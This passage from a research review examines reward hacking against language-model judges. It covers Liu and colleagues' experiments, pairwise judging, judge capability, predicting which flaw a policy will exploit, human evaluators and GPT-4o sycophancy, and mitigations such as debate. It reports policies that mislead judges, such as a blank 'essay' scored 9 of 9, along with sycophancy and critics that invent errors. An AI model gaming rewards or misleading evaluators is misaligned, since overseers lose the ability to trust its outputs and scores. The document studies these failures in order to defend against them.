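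The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. The team trained reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then, with reinforcement learning, to predict its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

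Training with non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four weights Liu and colleagues tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

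With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But one Llama policy had learned a systematic way of misleading the gold judge, which the team discovered by reading more than 100 of its outputs. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it wrote no essay, and the gold judge still gave it 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions already warned against outputs designed to win a high score, and strengthening the warning several times didn't help.

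The outputs also misled a judge that had no role in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers. On its creative-writing part, the same policy scored 89.6% against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline, higher than several much stronger models. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well there, so how well the outputs mislead a new judge depends on the starting model.

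Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers gave little warning of any of this:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge (maximum 100) | What happened to the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Gold score collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Gold score collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Gold score collapsed |
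| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Gold score high, from misleading outputs |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Gold score high |

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning caused the difference. These judges plausibly copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, so policies that learned to exploit them could exploit the gold judge too. If so, reward hacking can persist even with a more faithful reward model, because policies exploit errors in the judge, which premise 5 rules out, instead of errors in the fit, which are the cause according to premise 1.

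If developers had scored every output with gpt-oss-120b itself instead of training a cheaper reward model to imitate it, there would have been no learned reward model to exploit, but the missing essay would still have scored 9 out of 9. The experiment shows that such outputs would have been rewarded, but not whether a policy trained this way would have found them.

### Pairwise judges beside scoring judges

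Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with judges that choose the better of two answers. This is the closest published test of whether pairwise judgments resist hacking better than scores. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, with and without reasoning, on pairs labeled by the gold judge. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy, rewarding each answer by its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt, as Pref-GRPO does for images.

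The pairwise judges were accurate. They agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The outcome for the policies was nevertheless the same as with scores:

| | Scoring judge | Pairwise judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with a non-reasoning judge | Severe reward hacking | Severe reward hacking |
| Trained with a reasoning judge | High gold scores, from misleading outputs | High gold win rate, from misleading outputs |
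| Arena-Hard creative writing | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard hard prompts | 39.1% | 86.2% |
| Creative writing, no style correction | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| Hard prompts, no style correction | 34.4% | 97.2% |

The last four rows show the policies trained with reasoning judges. Their higher scores don't indicate better answers, because these policies earned them with outputs that misled GPT-4.1. If anything, the pairwise judge produced the more effective hack, since its policy's outputs misled GPT-4.1 on technical questions as well as creative ones and gave an 8-billion-parameter model a score level with that of OpenAI's o3.

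The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to the pairwise format, because the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the scoring judge in these rows had 4 billion. Training with the pairwise judge also took about six times as long on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. The team calls this part of the work an initial investigation. They evaluated the pairwise policies by win rate against GPT-4o and the others by score, so the curves can't be compared to tell which format delayed hacking longer. Both judges were trained on the gold judge's labels, so the experiment tested replacing scores with learned win rates but didn't test removing the learned model.

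In a preliminary test of pairwise judging, the Google DeepMind team used an off-the-shelf judge that had not been fitted to preferences for the task. The judge read two solutions to the same math problem, and the one it chose earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. Hacking was faster than with separate grading, even though the total number of judgments was the same. The team had expected pairwise judging to be harder to hack, because seeing a correct solution might stop the judge from accepting a wrong one. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the pairwise judge's choices depended on factors other than correctness.

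This might happen because a judge that has to pick a winner must reward one of two wrong solutions, presumably the more convincing one, while a judge that grades them separately can reject both. Two correct solutions also produce a winner and a loser, and only their style can separate them. Pairwise judging therefore creates pressure for persuasiveness when both solutions are right or both are wrong. The test had no separate validation set, so it is weak evidence about speed, but neither experiment gives any sign that comparing answers protects a language-model judge from reward hacking.

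### Judge capability and the gap to the policy

Developers need to know which judges will fail this badly. One view is that this depends mostly on the capability gap between judge and policy, so any fixed judge becomes less safe as policies improve. Another is that it depends mostly on the judge's own ability, so a good enough judge might stay reliable.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) tried to separate the two. It trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against eight off-the-shelf judges, in 12 combinations and 42 runs. Each judge assessed whether a solution was correct without access to the reference answer. The table covers the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

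| Judge | Correct rated above wrong | Wrong solutions accepted, before → late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 27% → 89% | 21% |

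Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 combinations, the depth of hacking correlated more strongly with the judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (−0.69) than with the capability gap (−0.30). The timing also counted against the gap as an explanation. Hacking began about 3.5 times sooner with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter judge than with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the first pair had a larger gap in the judge's favor.

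That favors the judge's own ability as the explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy they judged, and the exception solved the problems about as well as its policy did. The study therefore didn't test a judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the case that worries people most.

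Accuracy stayed roughly flat even with the best judges, and no combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy gained little accuracy from either reward.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether developers can tell before training which flaw a policy will exploit. A policy can learn a bad behavior only if it sometimes produces that behavior and the judge then rewards it. The paper therefore defines a flaw's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces the relevant behavior, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it.

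In this setup, each training step uses 256 responses. If a policy produces one kind of bad output 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, training rewards it about 3.1 times per step. If another kind appears 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, training rewards it about 2.3 times per step. The first kind should therefore take over sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept any given output of the second kind.

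Lyu and colleagues studied how a policy exploits a judge's flaws in 36 main runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems. The seven judges compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and 14 known kinds of degenerate output could fool some of them. The policy almost never produced such outputs on its own, so the team added small amounts of them to its fine-tuning data and varied the amounts between runs. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the highest production rate in only two.

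They then recorded predictions before ten further runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in all six runs with two planted flaws, and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one flaw. But it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later took over.

Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, which the policy initially solved about 17% of the time. On those problems, a degenerate output may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. This fits Zhou's finding that policies with low accuracy have the most opportunity to hack.

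The judge's ordinary accuracy was useless as a predictor here, slightly worse than chance. The previous study, in which better judges resisted longer, concerned a different flaw. In the GSM8K experiments, the policy fooled judges with fluent solutions that contained a real mistake, and a judge that is better at math catches more of those. Lyu and colleagues studied outputs with no mathematical content, which a test of ordinary answers doesn't include. A developer would have to check for both flaws.

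All of this assumes someone has listed the flaws in advance. The misleading outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment emerged only after hundreds of training steps, so an audit of the starting policy might well have missed them. Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which had no planted examples, showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so it is still unclear how much the method helps with flaws that arise naturally.

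### People as judges

People might be harder or easier to fool than language models. Three cases come up often in this debate, but we don't know that any of them involved a policy trained directly on people's pairwise judgments.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's work before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. Correctness hardly improved in either task, but people approved more of the answers:

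| Task | Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues trained the policy with a learned reward model in the question task and with an automatic check, designed to resemble how people test programs, in the programming task. Since neither task trained the policy directly on human verdicts, the experiment can't show what such training would do. It does suggest that direct training would have rewarded many of the same outputs, because people approved of them.

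These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims there. In the forum version of their critique, they say they still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The 2024 figures are therefore better treated as a hypothesis with one failed replication than as a measurement.

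GPT-4o is the practical example most people have in mind. OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

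The case isn't evidence on whether dropping a reward model helps, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it fitted one to the thumbs ratings, and those ratings are of single answers, not comparisons. It is better evidence on premise 5, because it shows real users rewarding behavior that the developer didn't want. Before the release, OpenAI also tested the model with a small share of users. Such tests track several measures, including users' preferences between answers shown side by side. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Pairwise preferences, at least as part of this mix, didn't reveal the problem.

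In the third case, from the same month, Meta advertised a high rating on the voting site Chatbot Arena when it announced Llama 4. An experimental chat version of the Maverick model had earned that rating, not the version Meta released. The site's operators later said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the experimental version for human preference. When they added the released version to the leaderboard, it ranked far lower.

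Meta hasn't published how it trained the variant, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the policy on votes directly or through a reward model. The gap in rank shows that developers can gain a lot of votes by changing a model's style. It doesn't prove that voters chose worse answers, since a friendlier style may be part of what they wanted. Still, a leaderboard built entirely on human pairwise judgments was open to this kind of optimization.

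### How much better judges help

Defenders of direct optimization can reply that these failures come from poor judges and that judges are improving. Some evidence supports this. In the GSM8K experiments, the best judge resisted exploitation much longer than the others, and Liu and colleagues found that judges that reasoned longer produced policies with higher gold scores. The second result is ambiguous because the highest scores came from misleading outputs.

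Zhou got the strongest result by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The same model had accepted 72% when it was told to recompute the solution itself and reject the answer if in doubt. The policy's answer was in view in both cases. Apparently the judge could solve the problems all along, but seeing the policy's answer swayed it.

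One reason to expect this to hold up under training is that a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the policy's accepts a wrong answer only when it independently makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Zhou trained a policy using a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented hacking but didn't make the policy more accurate.

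Making a judge commit to its own solution before judging works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a coding test, Zhou let a judge pick the best of 16 programs and compared the judge's acceptance rate with the share that passed hidden tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

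Critiques can help a judge that is weaker than the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the policy also plays a critic, which argues against each solution and earns the share of votes that the solution loses. With the critic, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%. The team considers the stability more important than the two-point gain, because developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

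Debate can also create a new way to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and the team thinks hacking is the default unless something restricts the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. When the team weakened the judge, the critic often invented mistakes. Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critique then made the judge more reliable. The paper also cites a concurrent study with a similar design in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse.

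Checkable evidence helps for the same reason a committed answer does, because it ties the verdict to something the policy can't change by being persuasive. But the successful tests of these methods all involve math or code, where a reference answer or a program could have supplied the reward instead. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work, and the debate paper warns that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer.
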